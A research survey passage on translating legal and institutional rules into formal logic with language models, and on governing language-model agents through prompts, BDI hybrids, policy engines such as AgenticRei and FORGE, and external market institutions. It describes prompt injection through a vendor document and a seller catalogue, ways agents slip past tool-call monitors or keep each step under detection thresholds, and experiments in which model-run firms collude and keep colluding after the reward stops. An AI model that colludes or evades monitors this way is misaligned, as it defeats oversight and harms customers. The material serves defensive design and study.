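A defeasible-logic program or an electronic institution needs the auction's rules in a formal language, and the work of translating rules by hand limited what anyone could build. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) timed fourteen people as they translated seven Italian legal texts into defeasible deontic logic. The translators took about four seconds per character on average, or two hours per page. Cristani and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, the Italian Criminal Code would take 2,813 hours. Only 485 of those hours would go into translating the code itself, and most of the rest into finding and translating test cases.

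Language models could remove much of the manual work of translating rules. The software in *PolicyKG* processed 81 pages of university policy in 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card. A person working at two hours a page would need about 160 hours. But the speed is useful only if the formal rules mean the same as the original text.

### One clause, two translations

Suppose the auction house adds this clause: "A buyer who has not paid by noon must pay a surcharge and may not bid, unless the house consents." A person or a model can translate it in six steps:

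1. Split the text. The sentence contains one norm about the surcharge and another about bidding.
2. Identify the parts of each norm. Both bind the buyer and apply if it has won a lot and not paid by noon. "Must" signals an obligation and "may not" a prohibition, though elsewhere "may not" can mean "might not". The house's consent is an exception.
3. Choose names for the facts. A program treats `paidByNoon` and `paymentOnTime` as unrelated, so the translator has to reuse the names in the existing rules.
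4. Write the rules.
5. Check the syntax, for example that the priorities between rules do not form a circle.
6. Test the rules on cases, by comparing the program's answers with those a person expects.

At the fourth step, one translator might write:

```
a1: won, ¬paidByNoon           ⇒O  surcharge
a2: won, ¬paidByNoon           ⇒O  ¬bid
a3: won, ¬paidByNoon, consent  ⇒P  bid
a3 > a2
```

Another might think that the exception covers the whole sentence, and add a defeater:

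```
a4: won, ¬paidByNoon, consent  ⤳  ¬surcharge
```

If a buyer misses the deadline with the house's consent, both programs let it bid, but only the first charges a surcharge. Both have valid syntax and treat every other buyer the same way, so test cases that don't involve consent would not reveal the difference. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an earlier system for translating access rules, whose structural tests missed errors of meaning.

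### How well language models translate

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on the Australian telecommunications code that Governatori had used to test Regorous. They used three subsections on complaints, divided into 22 snippets. The main prompt included three solved examples and told the model to define names, work out the if-then structure, identify the deontic types and then write the rules.

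Horner and colleagues tried several variations. They gave the model its earlier translations, a list of the names it had already used, or all the snippets at once. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 44 snippets from other parts of the code. They also had one model choose the names and another write the rules.

To score each translation, the researchers first checked whether it covered the whole snippet. An incomplete translation lost half its score. They then checked each rule's syntax, meaning, deontic type, conditions and names, in that order, and a rule that failed one check automatically failed the later ones.

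They also compared the models' output with 52 rules that experts had written by hand. Precision is the share of a model's rules that match one of the experts' rules, and recall is the share of the experts' rules that the model reproduced. These are some of the results for rules that matched in both conditions and conclusion:

| Model and method | Rules written | Rules matched | Precision | Recall |
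|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one snippet at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, best fine-tuned version | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for names, GPT-4o for rules | 44 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

No method reproduced more than 36 of the 52 rules. An older system based on hand-written parsing rules did about as well, with 59% precision and 67% recall, although its developers counted the experts' rules differently. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

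Some mismatched answers were correct. For example, the code requires a company to explain its escalation process to customers who dislike its timeframes or who want their complaint treated as urgent. The experts had left out the second group, so models that included it lost points. The models also labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly in this comparison.

Inconsistent naming was a more serious problem. The experts always wrote `resolvable15Days`, but the models wrote `resolveIn15Days` in one rule and `resolvedBy15Days` in another, so a fact that triggered the first rule would not trigger the second. When given a list of earlier names, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places.

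Cross-references failed for a similar reason. One clause lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable condition for this compliance, but no other rule made the condition true, so the program would not let a company close the complaint even if it had complied.

Horner and colleagues left out priorities between rules because the text needed few of them. Their results therefore do not show how well a model would handle an exception like "unless the house consents".

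### From policies to database checks

*PolicyKG* (August 2026) translates written policies into constraints that software can check against a database. The policies came from the Asian Institute of Technology and contained 443 rules. A small model, Mistral 7B, classified each sentence and wrote each rule as a logical formula. Fixed templates then turned the formulas into SHACL, a standard language for constraints on linked data.

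In one of the paper's examples, "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester" becomes a formula that obliges every student to pay a fee. The resulting constraint requires at least one fee payment in each student's record. The translation omits "before each semester", so a student who had paid once would pass the check every semester.

Errors occurred at several steps:

| Step | Errors |
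|---|---|
| Classify obligations | 18 of 308 (6%) |
| Classify permissions | 26 of 75 (35%) |
| Classify prohibitions | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Write a well-formed formula | 92 of 443 (21%) |
| Produce a constraint with valid syntax | 42 of 443 (9%) |

The 92 rules without a formula were mostly long or compound sentences. The software translated them directly into constraints, and 42 of these were invalid. On 69 constraints that the developers could test with sample records, precision was 98% and recall was 78%. However, the same project produced the reference answers.

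The pipeline handles names better than Horner and colleagues' prompts did because it matches each name to a fixed list. Matching raised the share of names that exactly matched the database's vocabulary from 50% to 87%. With a list for European data protection law, the names were right for 11 of 15 rules, compared with 1 of 15 without a list.

The classifier did much worse on 200 clauses from lease contracts than on the university's rules. Its F1 score for permissions, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.04. Leases often grant permission with the words "shall be entitled to", and the model classified these clauses as obligations because of the word "shall". *PolicyKG* proposes a special list for leases, but the current design uses its list only at the last step, after the classifier has made the mistake.

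This pipeline does not handle exceptions either. It recorded 12 cases in which one rule overrides another, but only as notes for a future program to act on.

### A form between prose and code

A translator can also write the rule in an intermediate form that people without training in logic can check. One such form comes from the "grammar of institutions", which the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995 for analysing rules and norms. The grammar's six-part version, ABDICO, consists of an attribute (who must act), an object, a deontic, an aim (the action), a condition and an "or else".

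Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, treat the "or else" as a link to a second complete statement. The auction's payment rule could then look like this:

| Component | Payment | Or else |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | the winner of the lot | the accountant |
| Object | the price, to the house | a surcharge, to the winner |
| Deontic | must | must |
| Aim | pay | charge |
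| Condition | once the auctioneer announces the sale; by noon the next day | if the winner has not paid by noon |

Filling in the right-hand column exposes a gap in the rules. Under Rule 4 the winner owes a surcharge, but the rule does not specify who charges it or whether the accountant may waive it. The coder must also decide whether the new clause, "unless the house consents", is a condition of the bidding ban alone or of the surcharge too.

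*IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025) describes a notation for labelling the parts of a rule within the original sentence, as in `A(the winner) D(must) I(pay) Bdir(the price)`. The words stay in their original order, so a reader can see which ones the coder has left unlabelled. Software then converts the labelled sentence into a table or a tree.

ABDICO entries are still in English, and ABDICO does not determine which of two conflicting rules takes precedence, so the entries need further translation. *Institutional AI* uses ABDICO records as a link between readable rules and the software that enforces them.

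### Is the translation faithful?

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if it allows only what the text's author intended, and complete if it allows everything the author intended. A correct translation is both. If the house wanted the surcharge to apply even when it had consented to late payment, the version with a4 is unsound, because it lets a buyer pay late without the surcharge. If consent was supposed to waive the surcharge, the version without a4 is incomplete. No program can choose between the two versions by itself, because only the author knows what the clause was supposed to mean.

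The house could ask a lawyer to review the formal rules, but Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos point out that legal experts are unlikely to know the formalism. A model can translate the rules back into English, though a reviewer who reads only the translation will miss any mistake the model makes in translating them.

Software can test such a round trip by translating the new English back into logic and comparing the formulas. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), 135 of 144 requirements produced equivalent formulas, and the other nine did so after one repair. This shows that the translation is stable, but it can still be wrong. The version with a4 could become "with the house's consent, no surcharge is due" and be translated back into the same rule, even if the house had wanted a different one.

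Test cases can catch errors in translated rules that seem plausible when read. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of a January 2024 model in which three of four translated rules ran and looked right but were wrong. One contained a check that could never fail. Only tests designed to distinguish correct versions from incorrect ones exposed these errors, and someone has to devise those tests.

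Checking a translation also requires someone to know the right answers. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) takes them from hand-made models of Dutch environmental law that citizens and businesses already use, though any mistake in those models then counts as correct. Experts may also disagree about a case. In one of Cristani and colleagues' test cases, a man poisoned his abusive brother. The sentence under the coded rules was life imprisonment, but one participant argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance.

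Another check is to compare independent translations. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three people translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. In a second phase, they agreed on terms before starting, and the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. A model that reproduces 69% of one team's rules may therefore do as well as another expert, although the two studies used different laws and measures.

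Agreement between two translators does not prove that a translation is right, because they can share a misreading, especially if both are copies of the same model. Disagreement is more informative. If only one translation includes a4, the house can look for a case where the two give different results, such as late payment with consent, then choose the result it wants and reword the clause. Translators of legislation often cannot get such an answer, because in some countries only a court can interpret a law authoritatively, and only in a case before it.

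All these checks can miss a translation that makes a deliberately vague term precise. Suppose the house cannot list every trick in advance, so it bans buyers who bid "in bad faith". A translator might define this as cancelling three bids in a week. A lawyer can understand that definition, a program can test it, and two translators with the same glossary may both use it. But it would let through every trick that involves no cancelled bids. A more faithful translation would leave `badFaith` for a person to judge, like the word "fair" in the telecommunications code.

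## Where explicit norms can sit in a language-model agent

A company that sends a language-model agent to the auction will have its own rules in addition to the auction house's. Suppose the agent must not reveal its client's price limit to outsiders and must report each purchase to the accounts department within an hour. The company can write these rules into the text the model reads. It can build a symbolic agent that follows the rules and consults a model for parts of its work. Or it can install a policy engine, which is software outside the model that checks each action before it goes ahead.

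| Where the norm is | What goes in | What decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | the rule in English, along with the rest of the prompt | the model | the model overlooks, misreads or disregards the rule |
| Symbolic agent that calls a model | formal rules and plans, plus the model's answers | the agent's program, partly on the basis of those answers | a wrong answer becomes a belief, or no plan fits the situation |
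| Policy engine | formal rules and a description of the proposed action | the engine | the action bypasses the engine, or the description omits something relevant |

### Norms as text

Many software projects already use the first option. *ActPlane* (2026) describes how they put their rules for coding agents in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which the software around the model passes to it. Nobody has to learn a formal language. A model may also apply a rule to cases that the rule's author never listed, such as a seller who asks the buyer whether 90 euros would be too much.

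In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield base their proposal on this ability. They argue that symbolic reasoning about norms is brittle and confined to narrow settings, while people discuss norms in ordinary language. In their example, a robot called Rosie looks after a child under three, who asks for large scissors to cut paper. Rosie queries a language model about whether fetching them would break a norm, and the model identifies two that it would break. Rosie then queries the model for an alternative and offers to bring safety scissors if the child's mother agrees. Rosie starts with only general norms, so nobody has to write a rule about scissors.

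Savarimuthu and colleagues concede that models invent facts and reason less well than people, that training them is expensive, and that examples of norms from particular cultures are hard to obtain. Developers would also have to rebuild existing agent frameworks so that a model's reply in English leads to the right action. Their paper contains no experiments. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* later found that models answer most questions about familiar norms correctly, but it did not test whether an agent acts on its answers.

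Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe this weakness in terms of probability. An instruction makes some actions less likely but rules none out. If a seller's catalogue contains a hidden instruction to send the price limit to the seller, the model receives both that instruction and the company's ban as text.

Changing a norm is also harder in a language model than in a traditional knowledge base. *Contemporary Agent Technology* points out that a programmer can add a fact to a traditional knowledge base once, and the system will use it from then on. A language model can use a fact in its prompt for the current session, but it needs further training to retain the fact permanently. If the company shortens the reporting time to half an hour, it has to put the new rule in every prompt.

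Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, propose keeping norms, commitments and relationships in a store outside the model. At each step, the agent would insert the relevant entries into a "persona description" with fixed fields. The contents of some fields are stable, such as the agent's role, values and responsibilities, while others change, such as its current priorities. They prefer this to a bare list of norms because such a list gives little guidance on open-ended behaviour. The model still interprets the description, so the store can ensure that the model receives the current rule but not that it complies. The paper reports no measurements. The earlier experiment in which assistants kept a ledger of their promises gives the idea some support, since the ledger helped most when the model also had a written policy.

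*Reading the Room*, by Wynn and colleagues, measures performance on a harder task, in which the agent has to work out the norm for itself. In the paper's debate experiment, one hidden norm was to write "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates rarely followed such norms, even in a version that used Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the debate questions stayed below 0.3.

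Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which a model edits each draft answer to fit the community's norm. They tried four designs, including one that imitated the other members' answers and one that compared accepted answers with rejected ones. The modules raised compliance substantially, although the results varied with the norm and the model.

But the modules also mistook members' habits for norms. In one case, the only norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module's description also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". To make such copying take up space needed for the answer, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave the members longer habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they had used in the modules. The company should therefore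 state its rules instead of expecting the agent to pick them up from colleagues. The experiment does not show how well a similar module would apply a rule given to it in writing.

### Symbolic agents that call a model

In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Virginia Dignum, who developed OperA, and Frank Dignum suggest building a traditional symbolic agent and letting a language model fill in specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. The model ensures there is always some result, and the agent checks whether it is the expected one.

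Their main reason is that a wrong action can be worse than no action. Suppose an assistant has to arrange a meeting with someone who is unavailable, and books one with someone else instead. Other agents may act on that booking before the user notices, and the user then has to find out which of those agents' actions to undo. An agent with no suitable action can ask the user immediately.

Dignum and Dignum concede that traditional agents are limited because someone has to add all their knowledge by hand, and that their own research community has failed to communicate and use its work. They argue that norms matter most when people violate them, as when someone speeds to get a partner in labour to hospital, and that language models will struggle to learn such cases because violations are rare and varied. But this example seems to favour the language model, which has probably read about it many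 times, while a BDI agent needs a programmer to foresee it.

Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that much of the current vocabulary renames old ideas. IBM, for instance, illustrates "agentic AI" with a smart home in which agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances work together to save energy. Researchers have called this a multi-agent system for decades. Botti worries that developers who do not recognise the old idea under its new name will overlook existing work on coordination, trust and communication standards, and repeat past mistakes.

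Botti accepts that language models are a real technical advance, since they can interpret an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps, which a BDI agent with a fixed library of plans cannot do. Botti expects the best systems to be hybrids that, for example, use symbolic reasoning for long-term planning and constraints and a language model for conversation. The argument about names is convincing, but it does not show that the old methods will transfer to language models. The BDI designs that filter or label plans need a program to read the plans in advance, and a language model has no plan library.

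Hybrid agents keep the library. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey existing work by whether the learned model handles the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They warn against "eliminativism", the tendency to drop these concepts because an agent seems to work without them. They say this may do no harm in a simple system with few agents, but it undermines the engineering of intelligent systems in general.

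According to Agiollo and Omicini, researchers propose dozens of frameworks a year that combine machine learning with BDI agents. Adding language models to established agent toolkits is rarer. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) does this for the ASTRA toolkit and cites a survey that found little similar work. It mentions ChatBDI, which uses a model as an interface between people and BDI agents, and a planned extension of the JadexV platform that has not yet been implemented.

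The most detailed proposal that includes norms is for teams of programmers. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, describe a coding agent written in the BDI language AgentSpeak. Here is one of its plans, slightly simplified:

```
+!develop_feature : current_task(T) & task_incomplete(T)
                    & query_LLM("Is T feasible?")
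   <- ask_LLM("Write code to implement T", Code);
      save_code_to_file(File, Code).
```

The first line contains the goal and two conditions, and the second adds a condition that a language model evaluates. If all the conditions hold, the agent has the model write the code and then saves it. The program controls the order of the steps, but a wrong answer from the model about feasibility can start the plan or prevent it from running.

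The formal part can fail as well. In the published example, the plan tests for `task_incomplete`, while the agent's rule defines `incomplete_task`. Unless another rule connects the two names, the agent will never write any code. A person would barely notice the difference, and a language model would probably interpret the two names as the programmer intended.

Dam and colleagues want the agent to check compliance at three points. It would reject or revise a goal that breaks a norm, such as storing private data. It would filter out a plan that breaks one, such as writing passwords for other services directly into the code. Finally, it would monitor its own actions and repair any violation, for example by deleting users' internet addresses that a badly configured tool had recorded.

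The second check is less useful when a model writes the code, because the plan above looks the same whether or not the finished code contains a password. Dam and colleagues say the agent will also check the model's output, but do not explain how.

One approach stores norms as records with four fields. In one example, the subject is the coding agent, the object is the testing agent, the condition is a finished task and the content is a test for privacy leaks. The record does not specify whether the test is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and it has no deadline. The approach represents commitments more clearly. If a team leader writes "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", a model translates this into a commitment from the leader to the coding agent, and a missed deadline can trigger a new commitment, such as passing the review to someone else.

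Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agent. They have not yet implemented the reasoning about norms and the commitments, and they report no tests of any part.

### AgenticRei: an outside check with duties

With a policy engine, the company does not have to know how the agent makes its decisions. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, report that several industry products now check actions this way, and that American and allied security agencies recommend checking every call, not just the agent when it starts. Their own system, AgenticRei, adds duties to the usual permissions and prohibitions. It builds on Rei, an earlier policy language based on deontic logic.

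Suppose an agent wants to install a program on a company server. AgenticRei handles the request in five steps:

1. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the call before it runs. It treats messages to other agents in the same way.
2. An extractor reduces the call to a subject, an action and a resource: this agent, install, that server. It also discards any credentials from issuers that the policy does not trust.
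3. The engine looks for rules that match. It can reason about categories, so a ban on reading protected health information also covers genetic test results if the company's vocabulary lists them as a type of such information.
4. The engine returns "permit", "prohibit" or, if no rule applies or something goes wrong, "default-deny". It attaches any duties that come with a permission.
5. The intercepting software either runs the call and adds the text of the duty to the result, or blocks the call and tells the agent that it violated a policy. It also records which rule matched and which version of the policy was in force.

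In simplified notation, the rule for this case and a priority rule from another example look like this:

```
permission  InstallSoftware
   on         managed hosts
   provision  notify the chief information security officer

priority
   higher     permission to export regulated data with a compliance waiver
   lower      prohibition on exporting regulated data
```

The word "provision" introduces a duty that arises because the engine permitted the act. The priority rule overrides the ban on exporting regulated data only if the agent has a waiver from the compliance authority that the policy names. The rule uses the superiority relation of defeasible logic to settle the conflict between a general ban and an authorised exception.

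Joshi and colleagues claim that two common policy languages, Cedar and Rego, have no construct for obligations. A policy writer who wants every data access logged has to write a separate rule that checks for an earlier log entry, and connect the two rules by hand. Cedar also resolves every conflict by letting the prohibition override the permission. The claim about obligations is fair as to the languages' built-in features, but a Rego policy can return structured data as well as yes or no, so a programmer could have it return a duty and write other software to track it. AgenticRei adds a standard way to do this, so that each company does not have to invent its own.

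AgenticRei enforces duties much less strongly than prohibitions. It blocks an agent's attempt to export data without a waiver, but an agent that ignores the duty to notify has already installed the program on the server. AgenticRei registers the duty with a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the difference and hope to automate more of the enforcement. The intercepting software, rather than the model, could carry out a duty as simple as sending a notification.

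AgenticRei also has to check whether the agent has fulfilled its duty. Joshi and colleagues plan to use signed receipts, for example from the security officer's system, which the engine could match to the duty. This would prevent an agent from clearing a duty merely by reporting that it had fulfilled it.

The auction company's reporting rule is harder to express, because AgenticRei attaches duties to the agent's own outgoing actions. The agent's action is the bid, but the duty to report begins when the auctioneer announces the sale. The company could attach to every bid a duty to report the purchase if the agent wins, but the software that tracks duties would then have to find out which bids had won.

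In their most elaborate example, Joshi and colleagues forbid a payments agent from making high-value payments on its own, but permit them with a treasury officer's approval. An approved payment carries a duty to file a report with the US authorities, and a "dispensation" waives that duty for exempt customers. The published policy has a gap for small payments. It permits only payments that the officer has approved, and the engine refuses anything without a permission, so the agent could not make a small payment on its own either unless another policy allowed it.

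The evidence for AgenticRei is five such examples and a preliminary speed measurement. On a single machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, most of it spent on communication between programs. The prototype only simulates credential checks, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents. They have not measured how many violations it prevents or how much legitimate work it blocks.

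### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The ban on revealing the price limit is difficult for any engine that looks at one action at a time. The buyer has to read the limit, and it has to write to the auction house. Each action is harmless alone, but a message written after reading the limit may reveal it. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations companies worry about have this form, and that an engine can only catch them if it considers the agent's path, meaning the sequence of steps so far. They define a policy as a function

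π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P its path, s* the step it proposes to take next, and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that considers only the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. A prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it influences what the agent proposes but does not evaluate the proposal.

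The shared record is necessary when a violation involves several agents. In one of their examples, a bank must keep its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, but together they have violated the required separation. If the record shows that the advisory agent has seen the deal, the engine can block the delegation.

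Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several policies with the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

They interpret v as the probability that the step violates at least one policy, which is correct only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so the engine may block a step that no single policy would have stopped. If all ten scores are due to the same feature of the step, 0.65 is far too high. The scores are also uncertain because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates.

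The paper reports no experiments. Two of its authors work for Kyvvu, which develops the policy engine that the paper describes as a reference implementation.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, have built an engine that uses the path, called FORGE. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a vendor, and the document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. This rule blocks the email:

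```
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An action is denied if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. The last two lines define dependence on untrusted input. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event through any number of steps. Two similar rules define `HasSecret`. The engine's decision does not depend on why the agent tried to send the email or whether the model detected the trick.

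The same rule would cause problems in the auction. The buyer reads its client's secret price limit and the seller's untrusted catalogue. If the engine treats everything the buyer has read as a possible influence on the buyer's later messages, it will block all of those messages, including bids. In FORGE, a denial always overrides a permission, so the company would have to add an exception for bids to the denial itself, for instance with the condition `not Bid(a)`. The buyer could then bid, but not negotiate in free text. Each bid would still reveal that the price limit is at least that high, which the company has to accept if it wants to buy anything.

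Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. FORGE stopped attacks about as well as an existing method that tracks the flow of information, and it let the agent complete substantially more of its tasks. This is better evidence than there is for AgenticRei, but it concerns prohibitions. The security tests don't show whether an agent fulfils a duty to report, because an agent that did nothing would pass them all.

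The guarantee also assumes that the policy matches what the user intended, that the recorded dependencies are accurate and that every relevant action passes through the engine. *ActPlane* gives an example where the last assumption fails. A coding agent writes a script that commits changes to a project, and later runs it. An engine that checks tool calls can check the request to run the script, but not the commit that the script makes. *ActPlane* therefore puts its checks in the operating system, which handles the commit whichever program starts it.

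Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not plan around the engine, an assumption they call fragile. An agent that remembered its earlier scores could learn to keep each step below the threshold and still reach a forbidden result. The engine could try to prevent this by simulating what the agent would do next before allowing the current step. But the simulation would probably need a language model too, and the engine might then give different verdicts on the same action.

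## Institutions that regulate language-model agents from outside

A company can put a policy engine around its own buying agent, but an auction house cannot install one in its customers' agents. It can only set the rules of its own market and respond to what the agents do there, as electronic institutions did. Several recent experiments apply this approach to language-model agents. Some of their results are guaranteed because the software allows nothing else, while others depend on how the agents behaved and could only be established by experiment.

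### The governance graph

The most direct revival of the older approach is the "governance graph" of *Institutional AI*. A theoretical companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, defines the graph by a set Q of standings that an agent can have, a set of permitted moves between them, and a function

δ: Q × Σ → Q

which gives an agent's next standing from its current one and an observed signal in Σ. The version for markets has five standings:

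| Standing | Consequence | Way back to "active" |
|---|---|---|
| Active | none | – |
| Warning | a public notice | expires after a set time |
| Fined | loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | a clean record, or credits earned by good behaviour |
| Credited | a short period of rehabilitation | expires after a set time |
| Suspended | cannot produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds | expires after a set time |

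A public file, the manifest, declares all of this before the market opens. After each round, the institution works as follows:

1. The market publishes every firm's quantities, prices and market shares.
2. A program called the Oracle compares these figures with fixed thresholds. If they suggest collusion, it opens a case that cites the evidence and the rule.
3. A procedure in the manifest selects a transition that fits the case and the firm's standing, such as "active" to "warning".
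4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest declares this transition and that no waiting period blocks it. It then applies the penalty and logs it.
5. Each firm receives a notice of its standing, its penalties, how to recover, and the other firms' standings.

Like AMELI, the platform for electronic institutions, the Oracle and Controller read the rules from a file and need no access to the agents' internals. But AMELI's graphs track the state of a conversation, and a bid that matches no arc is void. The governance graph tracks each agent's standing instead. Firms can produce what they like, and the system then changes what they earn, with only suspension making an act impossible.

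By design, the Controller can impose only the penalties declared in the manifest, and anyone with the log can trace a fine to its rule. The companion paper proves that no agent benefits from breaking a rule if the sanction exceeds the gain. The proof assumes that the institution catches every violation and that agents maximise their payoffs, so it does not show how language models will respond.

### Two firms and two products

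The researchers had language models run two competing firms. In every round, each firm chose how much of two products to make, up to 100 units in total. A product's price was 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm.

In the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where each firm's quantities are its best response to the other's, each firm produces about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each earns $1,800. The firms could not message each other, but they saw past quantities and prices and kept notes,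 so they could still arrive at such a division.

All firms were instructed to maximise long-run profit. In one condition, they had no governance. In another, each prompt included a written prohibition on collusion, market division and restricting output. In the last, the firms were subject to the institution. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against itself and the other two. Each of the six pairings had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

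The researchers gave each run a "collusion tier" from 0 to 4, based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, relative to the equilibrium.

| | No governance | Prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
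| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect. Under the prohibition, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

The firms complied at least partly because the institution enforced its rules. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. Dividing the market earns a firm about an extra $356 a round, while the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. A firm that expects this fine in more than about 56% of rounds therefore earns more at the equilibrium than by dividing the market.

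The conditions also differed in their text. The prohibition was fixed, while the institution's notices changed every round and included advice to "diversify across commodities" and a count of the firms' clean rounds. A condition with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

### Could firms satisfy the detector and still collude?

The Oracle looked for four signals: firms changing their output in the same direction at once, quantities that stayed unusually similar across firms, dominance of a product by one firm, and specialisation. The last two also determine the collusion tier, so the institution penalised firms partly for the same things the researchers used to judge its success. The researchers also chose the penalties partly for their effect on severe tiers in pilot runs, but they fixed the settings before any of the 90 reported runs.

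A low tier does not guarantee a fair price. Suppose each firm makes 35 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 25 of the other. The total for each product is 60, the same as when the firms divide the market, so customers again pay $70. Each firm earns $1,550, more than at the equilibrium. Yet the firms are less specialised than at the equilibrium and neither dominates a product as much, so this run would get tier 0, "no evidence" of collusion. The Oracle might still react to the similar quantities, depending on its threshold.

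Profits are a useful second measure because the tier does not depend on them. They fell by 16% under the institution, but fines also reduce profits, so the drop does not measure how far prices fell. The reported "profit excess" was 26.6 without governance and 22.1 with the institution, but these figures match a comparison of a whole run's profit with the two firms' equilibrium profit in a single round, $2,889. Since a run lasted at least 25 rounds, ungoverned firms earned at most about 11% more than they would have at equilibrium. Many of them had divided the market without getting the full benefit.

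The paper acknowledges that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Its experiment shows that firms responded to the institution, but it does not show whether more capable firms would find a division of 35 and 25.

Suspension may also be less effective than it seems. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), language-model agents that had begun to collude for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had stopped. When the researchers replaced one partner, the other kept colluding, and while the reward was still in place, collusion formed again even with newcomers that ran on different models. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but it often continued when they kept part of their memory. A suspended firm that returns with its notes may therefore resume colluding.

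### A ledger that judges every act

An institution can also refuse invalid acts instead of fining them. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. A ledger compares every attempted act with the actual state of the simulated world. It accepts the act into a permanent history or refuses it with a reason. The researchers chose five properties in advance:

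- There is only one accepted history.
- The ledger gives a reason for every refusal.
- An inhabitant's duties can be reconstructed from the ledger alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then left the ledger alone and interfered with the inhabitants' minds, which were ordinary deterministic programs at first:

| Change to the minds | What happened |
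|---|---|
| Every observation became a lasting belief | accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 a week |
| The minds stopped in the middle of a task and restarted afresh | they recovered their duties from the ledger, and their first accepted act came 20 simulated minutes after the stop |
| A language model replaced all the minds | accepted acts rose from 16–18 to 321–429 in a quiet week |
| A trusted source told the minds about a load of ore that did not exist | they made roughly 900 futile attempts per run to act on it |

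All five properties held throughout. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts based on the false report, which kept the falsehood out of the record but could not prevent the wasted effort. Minds that distrusted the source made no such attempts.

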